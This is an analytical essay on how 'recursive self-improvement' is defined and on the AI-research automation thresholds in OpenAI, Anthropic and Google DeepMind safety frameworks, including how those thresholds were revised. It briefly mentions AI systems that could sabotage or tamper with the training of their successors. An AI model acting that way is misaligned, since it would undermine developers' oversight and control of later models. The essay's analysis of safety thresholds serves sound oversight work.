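Writers can move from the loose reading to the strict one within a few lines. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI was helping to speed up AI research, and says this process is known as recursive self-improvement. It also quotes Clark's prediction of a system that could carry out the instruction "Make a better version of yourself" with no help. A reader could easily conclude that because AI had begun to speed up research, it had also begun to improve itself unaided. An opinion piece in Common Dreams moves from companies "using AI to automate research" to a loop in which the current AI "autonomously builds the next", and calls both RSI.

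A strict reading can understate an event just as easily. Almost any achievement leaves something for people to do, even if it is only paying for electricity, so a person who requires that *no* humans take part can say "not yet" indefinitely. In 2024 a group of scientists that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, suggested a red line with this weakness. As Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report it, no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". GPT-5.3-Codex had both, but so would a system that did all the other work itself while a person gave approval once a week and kept the servers running.

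### Not yet, already, or not much

Toner told TechCrunch that companies using AI for as much of their research as they can is "different from the classic definition of RSI", in which "there are no humans needed". Der Spiegel reports that Yang similarly does not call this RSI, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and because AI judges its own output so poorly that developers have to check it line by line. The first reason applies to everything in the table that a company uses at scale. The second was becoming less true when Yang gave it, since Anthropic already had Claude reviewing every proposed change, though imperfectly.

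People who call present systems an early form of RSI usually accept these facts. One respondent to *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* granted that the loop is incomplete when Claude Code writes most of the code used to improve it, but added that Claude is speeding up its own development "in a real way". The respondent then asked how little human involvement there would have to be for the loop to count fully. Doris Xin, whose machine-learning agent won 28 medals in a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, went further. She argued that "given infinite compute and infinite time horizon, we are already there", and that only ordinary engineering remained. But the early writers were alarmed by how fast such a loop would run, so she concedes nearly all of their point by assuming infinite time.

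In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) tried to be fair to both camps by distinguishing two versions of AI improving AI. He thinks the prosaic version, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories, has started at Anthropic, and his main evidence is the eightfold rise in merged code. The maximalist version, an AI that designs its own successor, hasn't arrived, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out. He doesn't consider the evidence conclusive, and he says the largest gap is creativity, meaning ideas that change the direction of the field.

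The division is useful, but the eightfold figure is not enough to support the claim about the prosaic version. A speedup compounds only if each gain helps produce the next. Output per engineer would also rise at an increasing rate if staff were learning to use the tools, or if each new Claude were better mainly because Anthropic had trained it with more computing power. To show compounding, the company would have to measure how much of each model's improvement came from using the previous model.

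In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The loop has to be closed, so that models keep producing better models. It has to amplify itself, so that the next models bring larger gains than the current ones. And it has to keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert thinks models will become central to AI development and the changes will be large enough to destabilize societies, but he expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential. GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't meet his first condition, and its flat results on OpenAI's research tests don't support the second.

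Lambert and Clark disagree about what will happen, and the next few generations of models should help to resolve that. Much of the disagreement between Toner and the people who speak of an early form is about terminology, so they could agree on every entry in the table above and still disagree. Even specialists who share a definition may forecast different outcomes. Toner's centre convened experts on RSI in 2025, and they split between those who expected an imminent explosion and those who expected slower progress and a plateau.

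### The thresholds that companies have written down

Companies can't leave the question open, because they have promised to take certain actions once AI research reaches a certain level of automation. Their safety frameworks come closest to setting an official threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would infer this from either a superhuman "research-scientist" agent or a speedup, sustained for several months, in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it released GPT-6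 Astra, which it said had reached Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for AI research. Either Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically and automation is a plausible reason. "Dramatically" means at least twice as fast as the best extended period before AI contributed much. In a footnote's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

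The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines one level by speed and another by capacity. A model reaches the first level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of "any team" at Google focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

| Threshold | Which process it concerns | What would trigger it |
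|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Assisted research | Every researcher gains as much as from a very capable engineer's help, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research without people, including successor design | A superhuman AI research scientist, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Anthropic, replacement | Research without people, including successor design | Models that could do the work of all its researchers and engineers |
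| Anthropic, acceleration | Assisted research or research without people | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Assisted research or research without people | Progress substantially above historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Research without people | A model that could do the work of "any team" improving AI |

None of the six rules measures whether a system has rewritten itself. If a model learned to edit its own weights, that would matter under these rules only through its effect on the pace or staffing of research.

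The companies' thresholds would also be met at different times. If automation tripled the rate of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed test for Critical. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify how much is "substantial", and "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, two milestones that might be years apart.

OpenAI's High level comes closest to what companies were already reporting in early 2026, and the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "not too high", on the grounds that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. But the framework defines High by the model's impact on researchers, while the two tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card measure what the model can do by itself. OpenAI ruled out High based on those tests. Its announcement the same day described researchers whose jobs had changed fundamentally in two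 months. Unlike the tests, that is evidence about impact, but it doesn't establish that the model had reached High, since changed jobs aren't a measured gain.

OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, praised that decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* on the principle that a model counts as High until somebody knows it isn't. The principle is harder to apply to self-improvement if the tests don't measure the quantity in the definition.

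The definition of the Critical level is also incomplete. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing this from a "superhuman research-scientist". The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation had evaluated. This matters because a loose definition leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it, and here that is only OpenAI, which would face the consequences of a positive finding.

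Finally, the frameworks differ in what would happen after a threshold is crossed. OpenAI commits to withholding a model until it has sufficient safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard regardless of what its competitors do. Krueger's limit is cruder than any of these thresholds, but the consequence of crossing it is much clearer.

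### Clarifying a threshold or moving it

When someone responds to a new system by saying that the threshold was really higher, they may be correcting a misunderstanding or changing the rules. To tell which, it helps to check whether the stricter reading was in the text before the system appeared.

Good's 1965 definition required a machine to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. GPT-5.3-Codex falls far short of this, and a person who points that out is reading Good correctly. Toner's "no humans needed" also fits the classic definition, if that means Good's, because the machines Good described do the designing themselves.

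Minsky's passage gives a less definite result. He required "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", including some self-understanding and some ability to recognize an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has a little of each, and it can certainly improve more than the very simple programs that were within reach in 1966. It is unclear whether its capacity is "genuine". Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to follow, so a reader might infer from its absence that the capacity isn't genuine. On that reading, nobody could recognize the threshold until the rapid process had begun, and it would be useless as a warning. A critic who says that "genuine" means "with no people involved" is adding a condition that Minsky didn't write.

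Yudkowsky set out the stricter reading well before the systems of 2026 existed. His 2002 account includes stages in which programmers still dominate, and it places true recursive self-improvement late in development. In 2008 he resisted a looser use of the term. He can therefore describe the systems of 2026 as falling short without changing his definition. But his account also places them in the middle of the process, so a reader who cites him for the view that nothing has begun leaves out most of the stages he described.

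The test also works on loose readings. Clark's prosaic version has no basis in Good's work, but Solomonoff's 1985 equations for a partly artificial community of scientists already described a compounding speedup with people still involved. Although he didn't call it recursive self-improvement, the idea is much older than the companies that now report such a speedup.

The test turns up some real changes when applied to the companies. OpenAI notes that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before models approached the capabilities in question, and the current wording was ten months old when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. However, the system card shortens the definition of High to "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer", which is not in the framework. This version is stricter, because a model could be fast and cheap enough to help researchers as much as such an engineer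 would, yet lack abilities that any engineer has. The change may just be the result of hasty drafting.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research, a lower one for fully automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the research threshold now in force is reached when AI replaces the entire research staff or doubles the pace of progress.

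The high bar was already in the earlier text, so Anthropic did not invent it later. Anthropic removed the low bar just as its models were getting close to it. Other commitments still serve part of the low bar's purpose. The company had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and another threshold now covers AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could tamper with the training of their successors. But Anthropic no longer regularly tells the public whether Claude can do a junior researcher's job. That question had become hard to answer by then. In a later survey of 18 Anthropic engineers, reported in *RSI is the new AGI*, five thought that Claude Mythos Preview could soon substitute for a mid-level engineer, given a better scaffold.

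The test fails on a smaller edit made in April. The February policy described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and the company replied that it meant the first. That choice is reasonable, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. But in March, the median respondent to Anthropic's poll of its research staff had estimated a fourfold gain in output. By that estimate, the company would already have passed the threshold if it referred to productivity. The original wording allowed both readings, so the test can't show whether the edit clarified the threshold or moved it.
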